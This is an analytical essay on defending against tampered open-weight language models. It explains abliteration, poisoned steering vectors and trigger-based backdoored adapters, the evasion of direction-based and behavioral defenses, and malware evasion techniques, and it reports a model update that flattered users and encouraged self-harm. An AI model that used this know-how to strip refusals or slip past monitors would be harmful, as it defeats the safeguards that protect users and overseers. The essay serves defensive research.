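# Removing Known Harmful Directions or Monitoring Behavior: Two Defenses for Tampered Open-Weight Models

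## Tampered open-weight models and the two defenses

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download, edit and run. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what text the model produces from its input. Developers usually train their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Users can't edit the weights to undo this training when a company runs the model on its own servers, but they can when they download the model. A tampered model is one that someone has edited so that it refuses less or misbehaves in response to a trigger. That person can then upload it for others to use.

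Researchers have proposed two defenses, direction removal and behavioral monitoring. Some behaviors follow particular directions in a model's internal state, and a defender who knows which directions are harmful can subtract them. Behavioral monitoring judges the model by its outputs and actions, either in tests or in use, without changing its internal state. Direction removal resembles early antivirus software, which searched new files for byte patterns from known malicious programs, until malware authors learned to change the bytes. An alternative to both defenses is the artifact audit, in which the defender inspects the file before running it, usually by comparing it with an original from a trusted source.

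Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has released. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Filters that screen prompts and answers don't help much either, since a user who has the weights can run the model without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly rates the safeguards of open-weight models as much easier to remove than those of closed ones.

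### Directions and the removal formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list, computes an update and adds it to the list. The numbers the model computes in this way are called activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed until someone edits them.

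A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of several thousand marks a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space that correlates with a behavior or causes it. Correlation is the weaker property, because the activations may shift along a direction whenever the model refuses, even if the shift doesn't cause the refusal. To test whether it does, a researcher has to add or subtract some of the direction and see whether the output changes.

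The usual way to estimate a direction is to compare averages. For refusal, the researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

d = (mean on harmful prompts) − (mean on harmless prompts)

This is the difference-in-means estimate. Dividing d by its length gives a vector r of length 1, the refusal direction. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, a harmful average of (5,1) and a harmless average of (2,1) give d = (3,0) and r = (1,0).

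To remove r from a vector v, one measures how much of v lies along r, which is the dot product v·r, and subtracts that much of r:

v' = v − (v·r)r

If v = (3,4) and r = (1,0), the dot product is 3×1 + 4×0 = 3, so the formula subtracts (3,0) and leaves (0,4). The result has no component along r, and the second number is unchanged. Mathematicians call this operation a projection.

The sign of r makes no difference, because replacing r with −r introduces two minus signs that cancel. The formula removes a vector's component along r whether that component is positive or negative, so (−3,4) also becomes (0,4). But if the harmful part of a vector lies along (0,1), removing (1,0) leaves it unchanged, and much of the dispute over this defense is about how often this happens in real models.

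### The 2024 finding

Refusal directions became famous through an attack. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one difference-in-means direction that passed both halves of the intervention test. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but refused far fewer when the direction was removed from their activations. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model replied that the information could be dangerous.

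They then edited the weights so that the model could no longer write anything along r. The result is mathematically the same as subtracting r during every run, but the change is permanent and saved in the model file. This edit, called abliteration, needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers, and it leaves most of the model's other abilities intact. For all but two of the 13 models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within the 99 percent confidence interval of the original. Accuracy dropped consistently only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

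The edit did not always stop a model from refusing. On a second set of harmful requests, the edited 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied only 4.4 percent of the time with its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and 62.9 percent without it. For the largest Qwen model, the system prompt made almost no difference. Arditi and colleagues also described their work as an existence proof, acknowledged that they had picked the direction using heuristics, and said that what they called the refusal direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

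Some later studies find that refusal has several dimensions, while others still find one dominant direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer models in five pairs and found that removing refusal had not become uniformly harder. Whether it was harder depended on the pair, the method and the attacker's budget.

### One operation, two users

Direction removal can be an attack or a defense, depending on what it is applied to. An attacker projects the refusal direction out of the model's own weights, and the model loses its refusals. A defender uses the same formula to project a direction out of something a stranger has supplied, such as a vector for use on top of the model, so that the vector can no longer push refusal up or down. The model keeps its refusals because nobody has edited it.

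In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) use the formula in this second way, with the direction that abliteration also targets. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) makes the double use explicit. Its method splits a composite vector into meaningful parts. Removing the parts related to rejection made a model comply more with harmful requests. The paper notes that one could also add those parts, or leave unwanted parts out of an intervention, but it did not test either.

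Direction removal can only take away something that is present in the model, a limit that is easy to miss in the antivirus comparison. An abliterated model has no harmful ingredient to remove, because the attacker tampered with it by removing refusal. To repair it, a defender would have to restore refusal. Direction removal, taken literally, therefore suits some kinds of tampering much better than others.

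### Four kinds of tampering

Abliterated weights are the simplest case. The file has the same format as the original, and the model behaves much the same on ordinary requests. But it mostly stops refusing, for every user and without a trigger.

Harmful fine-tuning is further training on examples of the behavior that the attacker wants. It requires more data than abliteration, because the attacker needs harmful answers as well as harmful requests. According to Casper and colleagues, it can add harmful capabilities as well as remove safeguards. A defense against one of these attacks may not work against the other. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defense against abliteration, treats harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat and does not test against it. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can also weaken a model's refusals, as Tse and colleagues recount,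 so a downloaded model that refuses less than its original has not necessarily been attacked.

Backdoored adapters are harder to detect. An adapter, or LoRA, is a small add-on file of low-rank weight changes that customizes a base model. "Low-rank" means that a few numbers can describe each change, which keeps the file small. A backdoor is hidden misbehavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for school mathematics and poisoned 5 percent of the training data, using five kinds of trigger. On one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the adapters solved about 72 percent of the mathematics problems on average, and harmful prompts that contained the trigger succeeded about 77 percent of the time. A user who checked such an adapter's mathematics would have no reason to suspect it.

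The defender has one advantage, a clean base model to compare with. Huo and colleagues use it to estimate what the refusal direction should be, then steer the combined model back toward that direction. Their method is additive. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines the subtractive alternative, in which the defender projects a subspace (several directions at once) out of the adapter.

Poisoned steering vectors are the newest of the four. A steering vector is a vector that the user adds to a model's activations while it runs to change its behavior, for example to make it answer in Spanish or in lowercase. People compute such vectors by difference in means, from pairs of texts with and without the desired trait. Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that an attacker can swap 4 to 6 percent of the tokens in those texts, mostly for near-synonyms, so that the resulting vector makes the model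 less likely to refuse. In eight combinations of model and trait, the poisoned vectors made the model comply with 20 to 55 percent of harmful prompts. With unpoisoned vectors, it complied with less than 11 percent in seven of the eight. The poisoned vectors still produced the advertised trait about as reliably as the unpoisoned ones. Recomputing the vector from the published texts does not reveal the attack, because those texts contain the swapped tokens.

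Tampering can also target behavior other than refusal. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) describes steering vectors with a hidden commercial payload that worked up to 97.8 percent of the time in tests on six brands. It is less clear how much this matters today. People already share ready-made steering vectors online, but Aidakhmetov and colleagues themselves say this is rare compared with sharing whole models.

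### Who the defenders are

Before release, the original developer can choose the training data, test how the model behaves after tampering, or try to make the refusal direction hard to find, which is the approach Brugere and colleagues take. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer see what people do with them.

A model hub is a site that stores and distributes models. The best known, Hugging Face, already scans every file for malware, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Cisco announced that it would supply the scanning for public files with an updated version of ClamAV, an antivirus engine. Another scanner, described on Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, looks for malicious code inside model files. These scans do not address the tampering discussed here, because an abliterated model need not contain any malicious code. It is a table of numbers like the original,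 with some of the numbers changed.

That leaves Hugging Face with its content policy, which prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October the company took down a model that its maker had marketed for offensive hacking. Others with similar descriptions stayed up, among thousands whose tags advertise missing safeguards. Deciding which models to remove is hard because stripping a model's refusals doesn't show what anyone means to do with it. Arditi, whose work started the practice, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn".

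A hosting company, which runs models on its own servers and sells access to them, is in the strongest position after release because it holds the weights and handles the traffic. It can inspect the model file, filter requests, limit their rate, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. An organization that deploys a downloaded model in its own product has similar powers over that product, but often has less expertise and less reason to look for tampering. If it builds on a stranger's adapter or steering vector, it is also the most likely victim. According to Tse and colleagues, it is still an open question who is responsible for the harm when somebody modifies a model after release.

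None of these defenders supervises a person who tampers with a private copy at home. That person will not run a direction-removal tool against their own edit, and no monitor checks their outputs unless they install one. Ordinary users need no skill to get a tampered model, because a capable team can strip a model's safeguards once and release the result for them to download and run, as Tse and colleagues describe. Both defenses therefore protect people who receive a tampered file without wanting one, and intermediaries who would rather not pass it on. Neither stops a willing user with their own hardware, so stopping such users is not a good argument for either defense.

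### What the antivirus comparison asks

The comparison is loose unless it specifies which features made antivirus signatures evadable. Each signature was a pattern from a malicious file that analysts had already caught, so it came after the first infections. It captured how the file looked but little of what the program did, so a malware author could change the look and keep the effect, often with little effort. And because the scanner ran on ordinary computers, the author could obtain a copy and test each new version against it before releasing it.

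Direction removal shares the last of these. An attacker who has the open weights can estimate the same refusal direction as the defender and privately test the tampering against it. The need for an earlier victim applies less to direction removal, because a defender can estimate the refusal direction from general harmful and harmless prompts without having seen the attack. In that respect, the direction has at least some tie to the behavior itself, not just to one bad file.

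The value of removing known directions depends on how strongly each direction is tied to the harmful behavior. If a model has only one route to that behavior, an attacker who avoids the blocked direction also loses the effect, and the comparison with signatures fails. If there are many routes, a blocklist of directions will lag behind attackers much as a blocklist of files did. The defense's value also depends on whether subtraction destroys the behavior or only suppresses it until a little more training brings it back, and on how much work an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs around it, must do for each new variant.

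Behavioral monitoring doesn't require knowing how a model was tampered with. But it only detects harmful behavior that occurs during monitoring, so it can miss a backdoor, which produces that behavior only when its trigger appears.

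## What happened to antivirus signatures and behavioral detection

Antivirus companies have used both approaches against malware, so there is a long record of how attackers responded to each. Antivirus products still rely on signatures in 2026, even though attackers learned to evade them and people often say that signatures failed and behavioral detection replaced them. Behavioral detectors have also had trouble with evasion, as well as false alarms.

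### How a signature works

A signature is a rule about a file's contents that a scanner can check without running the file. *Signature Knowledge Shielding* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three common types. A hash is a short code computed from all the bytes of a file or of one section of it. Changing one byte changes the hash, so a hash signature matches exact copies and almost nothing else. A byte pattern describes a stretch of bytes and can include wildcards, positions that match any byte, so one pattern can match a family of related files. A logical signature combines several conditions, such as two pieces of text that must both appear.

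Yang and colleagues give an example from WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. ClamAV, the engine Cisco chose for scanning Hugging Face's files, has a signature for it. One branch of that signature matches when a file contains both ".wnry" and "tasksche.exe". If someone deletes the final "e" from "tasksche.exe", that branch no longer matches.

Analysts usually write a signature only after the first infections, and a virus can spread quickly in the meantime. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes five trial attacks that Cohen ran, with permission, on a shared Unix computer in 1983. Each gave the attacker full control in under an hour, and the average was under 30 minutes.

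### Why signatures are easy to evade

A signature describes a file, but many different files can do the same harm when they run. Cohen's paper defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Its example virus writes 1234567 on the first line of every file it infects so that it can skip those files later. A defender can look for that line and refuse to run any file that has it, but the attacker can defeat this check by changing the mark to 123456.

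Cohen also describes a virus that inserts random, useless statements between its own instructions each time it copies itself. Some of the viruses in the experiments were under 100 bytes, which left plenty of room for padding, and the number of possible versions was very large.

Malware authors have three main ways to vary a file automatically. Packing compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores it in memory when it runs, so few of the original bytes appear in the file. Polymorphic malware encrypts itself with a new key for every copy and also varies the restoring routine, so that scanners can't match that routine either. Metamorphic malware rewrites its whole body into equivalent instructions for each copy, so it doesn't need encryption. Antivirus companies responded to packing and polymorphism by letting suspicious files unpack themselves inside a simulated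 computer and scanning the result. This works less well against metamorphic malware because unpacking it doesn't reveal a constant original.

Attackers can find the bytes that trigger detection by repeatedly altering part of a detected file, scanning it again and checking whether the verdict changes. Yang and colleagues recount the results of AVHunter, a tool that automates this search. In 97 percent of the ClamAV samples for which researchers could recover the true matching region, the bytes AVHunter found overlapped with that region. On commercial products, changing the bytes it found could get a malicious file past the scanner, and pasting them into harmless files could make the scanner flag those files.

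An antivirus company can limit how many files a person submits to its online service, but this doesn't help when the attacker runs the scanner on their own computer. Yang and colleagues instead add decoy signatures, so that the verdict also changes at many places unrelated to the real rule. In their prototype, this multiplied the average number of scans an attacker needed by up to 282, while falsely flagging fewer than one additional harmless file per thousand. They present this as a way to make extraction harder, not to prevent every extraction. How much harder it becomes depends on the time and effort each scan takes, which is very little when the scanner runs locally.

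### What theory rules out

Cohen proved that no program can always distinguish viruses from other programs. The proof starts by assuming that a procedure D can do this. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and infects other files only if D returns "not a virus". If D returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "not a virus", the program infects other files, so it is a virus and D is wrong again.

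A similar argument applies to variants. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether two versions of a virus do the same thing. Cohen constructs two versions that each run this procedure on the pair. If the answer is "the same", one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If the answer is "different", neither prints anything, so they are the same. The procedure is wrong in both cases, so no scanner can be guaranteed to recognize every rewritten version of a virus it has on file.

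Cohen argued that monitoring a program's behavior does not avoid the problem, because a virus uses the same system services as legitimate software. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, even meets Cohen's definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether a particular use spreads an infection depends on the input, so to know in advance, the defender would have to judge the input by its appearance, which the first proof rules out. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur's review of such impossibility results includes the detection of trigger-based behavior, the malware counterpart of a backdoor in a model.

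These results rule out only a detector that is never wrong about any program. They don't show how often a good detector will be wrong about the programs people actually encounter. Cohen also pointed out that although no scheme can detect every virus, some scheme can detect each one. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice.

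Cohen's proofs also don't apply directly to language models, because they concern general-purpose programs, which can run a detector on themselves and act on its answer. A language model with a fixed input limit can receive only a finite number of prompts, so a defender could in principle test them all. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of just 20 tokens, and nobody will ever test more than a tiny fraction of them. Cohen's practical lesson about variants is more useful here. Whether it holds for models depends on how many different edits produce the same harmful behavior, which his proofs don't establish.

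### A test on three worms

By the mid-2000s, researchers had built scanners that looked for what code would do rather than for particular bytes. These scanners still used static analysis, meaning they examined the program without running it. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) tested how well this approach resisted an attacker who knew about it.

Moser and colleagues hid the numbers in a program by replacing each one with a calculation that always produces the same result, although this is hard to tell without running it. The computer uses these numbers to find its next instruction and to locate data in memory, so an analyzer that can't read them loses track of what the program does. In one version, the result depends on whether a logical formula has a solution, and no one knows a fast method for answering that question in general.

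They wrote a tool that makes these changes in a compiled program, without its source code, and applied it to three real worms, one version of Klez and two of MyDoom. The rewritten worms still worked. Four commercial scanners that had recognized all three originals missed the rewritten worms in 8 of 12 cases. Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three, while McAfee and AntiVir missed one each. McAfee's two remaining detections relied on bytes in the file's data section, which the tool had not changed. When the researchers overwrote those bytes, McAfee missed these two worms as well.

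The more advanced detector did no better. It searched for code that looks up the name of its own file and then copies that file elsewhere, which is how these worms duplicated themselves. It detected all three originals but none of the rewritten versions. The rewritten worms still copied themselves this way, but the detector could no longer identify which system functions they called or trace the file name from one call to the next.

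In tests on Linux programs, the disguise more than tripled the size of the code on average, and programs that compute heavily ran about 50 percent slower. This matters little to someone whose program runs on other people's computers. The tool was also fairly reliable. Of the 774 Linux applications that the researchers rewrote, 11 crashed.

Direction removal is arguably more like this advanced detector than like a byte signature, because a direction has some connection to behavior, as the search for self-copying code did. The worm experiment shows that such a connection can be real and still fail when an attacker targets the way the defender infers behavior. It doesn't show that directions will fail in the same way, because an attacker may have less freedom to rearrange a model's activations than to rearrange program code.

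Moser and colleagues considered flagging any program that shows signs of disguise, but legitimate companies also disguise their code to protect it from competitors. They thought running the program and watching it was more promising, since most of these disguises stop mattering once the code executes.

### Watching what programs do

A program needs the operating system's help to do almost anything outside its own memory, such as opening a file or starting another program. Each request for help is a system call. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the order of these calls while a program was working normally and then looked for departures from it. This method, called anomaly detection, requires no examples of attacks.

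The method moves a short window along the record and notes which calls follow which, and at what distance. In the paper's toy example, the normal record is open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close, and the window covers four calls. If the fourth call in a new record is open instead of mmap, the new record contains four pairs that never occurred at those distances in the normal one. A record of eight calls contains 18 pairs at this window size, so the mismatch score is 4/18, or 22 percent.

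Most of the real experiments used sendmail, a Unix program that delivers email. Forrest and colleagues chose it because it is complicated and had several documented attacks against it. They sent 112 test messages covering as many normal variations as they could think of, including long, encrypted and bounced messages. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls, the resulting database had only about 1,500 entries. They estimated that it covered about 0.00005 percent of all possible patterns. Sendmail's normal behavior was very repetitive, which made unusual behavior easier to spot. Other ordinary programs had mismatch scores of roughly 5 to 32 percent when compared with sendmail's database.

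They then recorded successful intrusions, failed ones, and a harmless error in which two accounts forward mail to each other endlessly. These are the scores for a window of 11 calls. The lpr attack targeted a printing program, so its score comes from a separate database of that program's normal behavior.

| Event | Outcome | Mismatch score |
|---|---|---|
| syslog attack, four runs | successful intrusion | 1.7 to 5.3% |
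| sunsendmailcp attack | successful intrusion | 5.2% |
| lpr attack | successful intrusion | 2.2% |
| decode attack | successful intrusion | 0.3% |
| sm5x attack | failed intrusion | 2.7% |
| sm565a attack | failed intrusion | 0.6% |
| forwarding loop | harmless error | 2.3% |

Every attack produced some mismatches, a good result for such a simple method. But the harmless forwarding loop scored higher than the decode attack and one run of the syslog attack, so no single threshold could catch all the sendmail attacks without also flagging the loop. Forrest and colleagues did not set a threshold or measure a false positive rate, and they described their results as preliminary.

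They also named two kinds of attack they expected to miss. One exploits the brief moment between a program creating a file and restricting access to it, during which the program makes only its usual calls. In the other, an intruder uses someone else's account. The intruder may not need a malicious file, in which case a signature scanner would miss the attack too.

### Imitation and false alarms

An attacker who knows what a detector counts as normal can try to keep the attack within those limits. Cohen noted in 1987 that a virus can work below a detection threshold if the attacker knows what it is. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) showed that this was a practical problem for detectors like the one Forrest and colleagues had introduced. They modified an existing attack so that it did the same damage without triggering pH, a later detector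 based on Forrest's idea.

Forrest and colleagues had hoped that each site would have its own database of normal behavior, so an attack that succeeded at one site might fail at the next. Wagner and Soto replied that most system software behaves much the same on machines with the same operating system and configuration, so an attacker could closely approximate the target's database by studying similar machines. They also warned that wide use could lead to a detector's downfall by giving attackers more reason to evade it.

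Still, imitating normal behavior was harder than changing a few bytes. Wagner and Soto called evading signature-based detectors "child's play", while a mimicry attack required studying the detector carefully and searching for a sequence of actions that was harmful but looked normal. A program could evade this kind of detector by making no system calls, but then it could do little to the rest of the computer. Attackers therefore needed the behavior that the detector observed, which is the best argument for behavioral detection in the history of malware. But these detectors observed only part of that behavior. Most ignored the details of each call, for example, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening the password file.

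False alarms were a separate problem. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so few organizations used anomaly detectors for computer networks when researchers had published so many. They answered, in part, that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new. Network traffic also varies so widely that much of what looks unusual is harmless. Somebody has to investigate each alarm to find out whether the unusual traffic is an attack. Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is low.

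### Antivirus products in 2025 and 2026

Current products scan a file first and then watch it if it runs. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) gives an idea of how much each stage contributes. In March 2026, the independent laboratory tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 malware samples. It scanned each sample online and offline, then ran any samples the scans missed to see whether the product could still prevent or undo the damage.

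On average, the products detected 91.2 percent of the samples offline and 96.8 percent online. After the laboratory ran the remaining files, the average protection rate was 99.79 percent. The online scans missed about 320 samples in 10,000, but only about 21 did lasting damage. The difference was largest for Quick Heal, which detected 88.3 percent online but protected against 99.50 percent. Behavioral detection doesn't account for all of this improvement, because some products recognize known malware only once it is running.

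Other tests from this period also report very high rates, such as AVLab's *Recent Results in September 2025* (2025), in which 15 products blocked an average of 100 percent of 401 samples. But results like these are weak evidence of how well products stop attackers who adapt. AV-Comparatives chose samples that were already common, stopped collecting them at the beginning of February and tested the products in March with their latest updates, so the antivirus companies had about a month to learn about even the newest samples. These figures don't measure how well a product detects a new variant that its author has already tested against that product, which is harder.

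They do show how false alarms limit a detector. The 20 products raised between 2 and 54 false alarms on clean files, averaging 14. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test* (2026) calls a high malware score "effortless" for a company that accepts false positives, and the laboratory gives lower awards to products that raise many. F-Secure and TotalAV blocked 9,998 of the 10,000 samples, more than any other product, but missed the top award because each had 19 false alarms. Kaspersky blocked 9,997 samples and had two false alarms.

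According to Yang and colleagues, signature matching remains central to antivirus products because it is efficient and rarely flags a harmless file. Machine learning detectors produce more false positives and get worse when new files differ from their training data, so companies use them to supplement signatures. Signature matching also stops a known file before it runs, while a behavioral detector has to let the program start. Some malware evades signatures, so they aren't enough on their own, but much of the malware in circulation is old or copied, and signatures filter out most of it with little computation.

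Attackers can still test their malware against these products, and they don't need to test against all of them, because half of the 20 products in the March test use one of three detection engines, from Avast, Avira and Bitdefender. To make testing harder, companies keep some of their detection rules on their own servers. AV-Comparatives notes that this prevents malware authors from adapting quickly to new rules, but the protection weakens when the computer is offline.

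### Code signing and allowlists

A defender can try to recognize good files instead of bad ones. With code signing, a software publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to a program, and the user's computer checks that the program came from that publisher and that nobody has changed it since. An allowlist is a list of approved programs, and a computer that enforces it strictly refuses to run anything else. Rewriting a worm doesn't get it past an allowlist, because the new version isn't on the list either.

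Antivirus companies also use allowlists less strictly, to avoid flagging well-known harmless files. AV-Comparatives notes that false alarms can increase when a computer is offline, partly because the product can't check the list of approved files on the company's servers.

Cohen reached a similar conclusion from theory. The only policy he could prove safe was isolation, in which people don't share programs at all, and he considered this unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work. He also described a looser rule, under which a user accepts files from certain people only after a trusted third person certifies them. Such rules tend to become stricter over time. Tracking exactly where every piece of information came from is impractical, so cautious administrators block harmless files too, which makes the system less useful for sharing.

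A publisher's signature also proves only where a file came from. Cohen describes a modified C compiler that added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program, and that passed the modification on to new versions of itself. A programmer could read every line of the login program's source code, find nothing wrong, compile it and sign the result in good faith. A publisher could likewise sign a model file without knowing it had been tampered with. An allowlist also blocks every program that nobody has approved yet, and people who download models often want versions modified by strangers.

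### Five properties for comparing model defenses

The malware record suggests five properties that determine how well a defense holds up, and they apply to tampered models as well.

To get past a defense, an attacker has to make a variant that still does the same harm. This takes almost no effort against a byte signature, and a tool such as the one Moser and colleagues built can do it automatically. Imitating normal behavior takes more work because someone has to study the detector first. Against direction removal, the attacker has to tamper with the model again in a way that avoids the blocked direction, then check that the harmful behavior is still there. This might take a few minutes of automated training or a whole research project.

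The number of equivalent variants matters separately from how hard each one is to make. A program has a practically unlimited number of them, so no list of signatures is ever complete. If a harmful behavior in a model can use only two or three directions, a defender could block them all. That possibility is the main reason to take direction removal seriously despite its resemblance to signature matching.

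An attacker's ability to test against a defense depends mostly on where the defense runs. Attackers can test as often as they like against a scanner on an ordinary computer, while rules on a company's server slow them down. They can also test freely against direction removal, because they have the open weights. A hosting company can keep the details of its behavioral monitor secret, though customers may still learn something from which requests it blocks.

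A scanner's false alarm blocks a harmless file, and the user usually notices. A behavioral monitor's false alarm interrupts a legitimate user or wastes an analyst's time. Direction removal raises no alarms, but it can make a similar error by removing something useful along with the harm, such as part of the style that a steering vector was supposed to produce. A defender who doesn't test for this error may never find it.

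Finally, these defenses depend on who controls the machine. Antivirus software works on computers whose owners want it there, and an allowlist works only if the person who wants to run a forbidden program can't edit the list. A hosting company can likewise enforce the model defenses on its own servers, but nobody can enforce them on a private computer.

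## The case for removing known harmful directions

Malware authors could escape signatures by changing the bytes they matched, because those bytes usually did none of the harm. By contrast, Arditi and colleagues showed that adding or subtracting the refusal direction changes what the model does.

Suppose a model's refusals depend entirely on one direction in its activations. To stop the model from refusing, an attacker's steering vector has to push activations backward along that direction, so a defender who removes this component from the vector removes the harm. A vector built without the component would pass through the defense unchanged, but it would have no effect on refusal.

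Real models are messier than this, so the strength of the argument depends on how much of the harm a known direction carries and how much harm an attacker can still do without using it. Few of the researchers who have tested direction removal mention antivirus, but their experiments are relevant to both questions.

### Cleaning a poisoned steering vector

Aidakhmetov and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used their own poisoned steering vectors, which had made models comply with 20 to 55 percent of harmful prompts. The vectors covered four traits (answering in Spanish, French, lowercase or bold type) on each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

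To clean a vector, the defender runs the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, computes the refusal direction at the layer where users will add the vector, and subtracts the vector's component along that direction. The defender computes the direction once for each model and layer. After that, cleaning each new vector takes one dot product and one subtraction, with no retraining. The attacker needs about ten minutes on a data-center GPU to poison each vector, so in this case the defense takes less compute than the attack.

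The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The clean steering vectors were almost at right angles to the refusal direction, with cosines between −0.10 and 0.10. Poisoning turned them toward the reverse of the refusal direction, which suppresses refusal, and raised their average cosine with that reversed direction to between 0.22 and 0.59, depending on the combination. Even at 0.59, subtracting the harmful component leaves about 81 percent of the vector's length, and the advertised trait depends mostly on what remains.

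Removal lowered the attack success rate in every combination, by 9 to 51 percentage points and by 27 on average. On average, it closed 82 percent of the gap in success rate between the poisoned vector and a clean one. In three combinations, the repaired vector was at least as safe as the clean one. The share of harmless answers with the advertised trait changed by at most 9 percentage points, and the average change was close to zero.

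The defender doesn't need to know which vectors are poisoned. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues cleaned vectors that nobody had tampered with, attack success moved by at most 5 points and the advertised trait by at most 2, excluding one vector that barely worked before cleaning. A model hub could therefore clean every steering vector it receives, except those legitimately meant to change how often a model refuses.

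Inspecting the texts worked much less well. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag any text that looked harmful or tampered with. It flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts included as a check, but only 17 of 960 poisoned texts. Eleven of the 17 came from one original text about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which the attack had replaced the refrigerator with things like a bartender. The other texts mostly looked innocent, but the vectors computed from them pointed measurably toward compliance.

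### When the attacker avoids the direction

An attacker who knows about the defense can try to suppress refusal while relying less on the refusal direction. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this on the Llama lowercase vector, which had the highest attack success of the eight. They assumed a defender who rejects any vector whose cosine with the reversed refusal direction exceeds a cap, and reran the attack while keeping the vector's cosine below that cap.

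With a cap of 0.10, attack success fell from 55 percent to 5.7 percent. The clean vector's rate was 4.3 percent, so only about 3 percent of the increase from poisoning remained. The capped vector still produced lowercase answers 87 percent of the time. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tried five caps between 0.05 and 0.30, and no more than 9 percent of the increase remained under any of them.

This is the result we would expect if the causal argument is right. The worms that Moser and colleagues rewrote kept copying themselves after scanners could no longer detect them, but here the attacker gave up nearly all of the effect to pass the check.

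The result, though, covers only one combination, and it tests a screen that rejects suspicious vectors, not the projection that repairs them. The attacker's search also still chose word swaps by how far they turned the vector toward the reversed refusal direction, and the cap only set where it stopped. Under the loosest cap, 0.30, the search reached only 0.21, although the unrestricted search had reached 0.48, so the restricted search may have become stuck. An attacker could instead measure compliance directly and accept any change that increased it, whichever direction it used. Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not test that attacker, any model above 8 billion parameters, or any harmful direction other than the one for refusal.

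### How much of the damage lies along the refusal direction

Steering vectors can weaken refusal even when nobody has poisoned them. These vectors allow a fairer test of the causal claim because no attacker has aimed them at the refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) examined six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. Some vectors raised the success rate of simple jailbreak prompts by up to 57 percentage points, while others lowered it by up to 50.

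Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made the model less safe, and those that pointed along it made it safer. For a jailbreak that makes the model start its answer with a prescribed sentence, the cosine between a vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2 percent in the smallest, Qwen 3B.

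Li and colleagues then removed the refusal component from each vector to test whether it helped cause the changes in attack success. In the five larger models, the vectors' average effect on attack success, in either direction, shrank by about 15 to 25 percent. In Qwen 14B, for example, the average effect on the prescribed-sentence jailbreak fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. They conclude that the component causes part of the damage. They suggest that most of the effect remained because refusal may depend on several directions, or because later layers of the model may rebuild the component.

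The difference between 82 percent and 15 to 25 percent matters for judging this defense. Aidakhmetov's attacker turned each vector toward the direction that the defender later removed, so removal undid most of the attacker's work. The vectors that Li and colleagues studied weakened refusal without being aimed at that direction. The high correlation probably means that a refusal component tends to accompany other harmful components, which the projection leaves in place. If an attacker stops aiming at the refusal direction, the defense might therefore be only about as effective as Li and colleagues found.

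A better choice of direction can close much of this gap. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used an optimizer to search for the most harmful direction, the one whose removal best restores the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Their method, CAST, requires that the vector keep its intended effect and that the model not refuse more harmless requests. They tested it with vectors for three traits under seven conditions: harmful requests on their own and with six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

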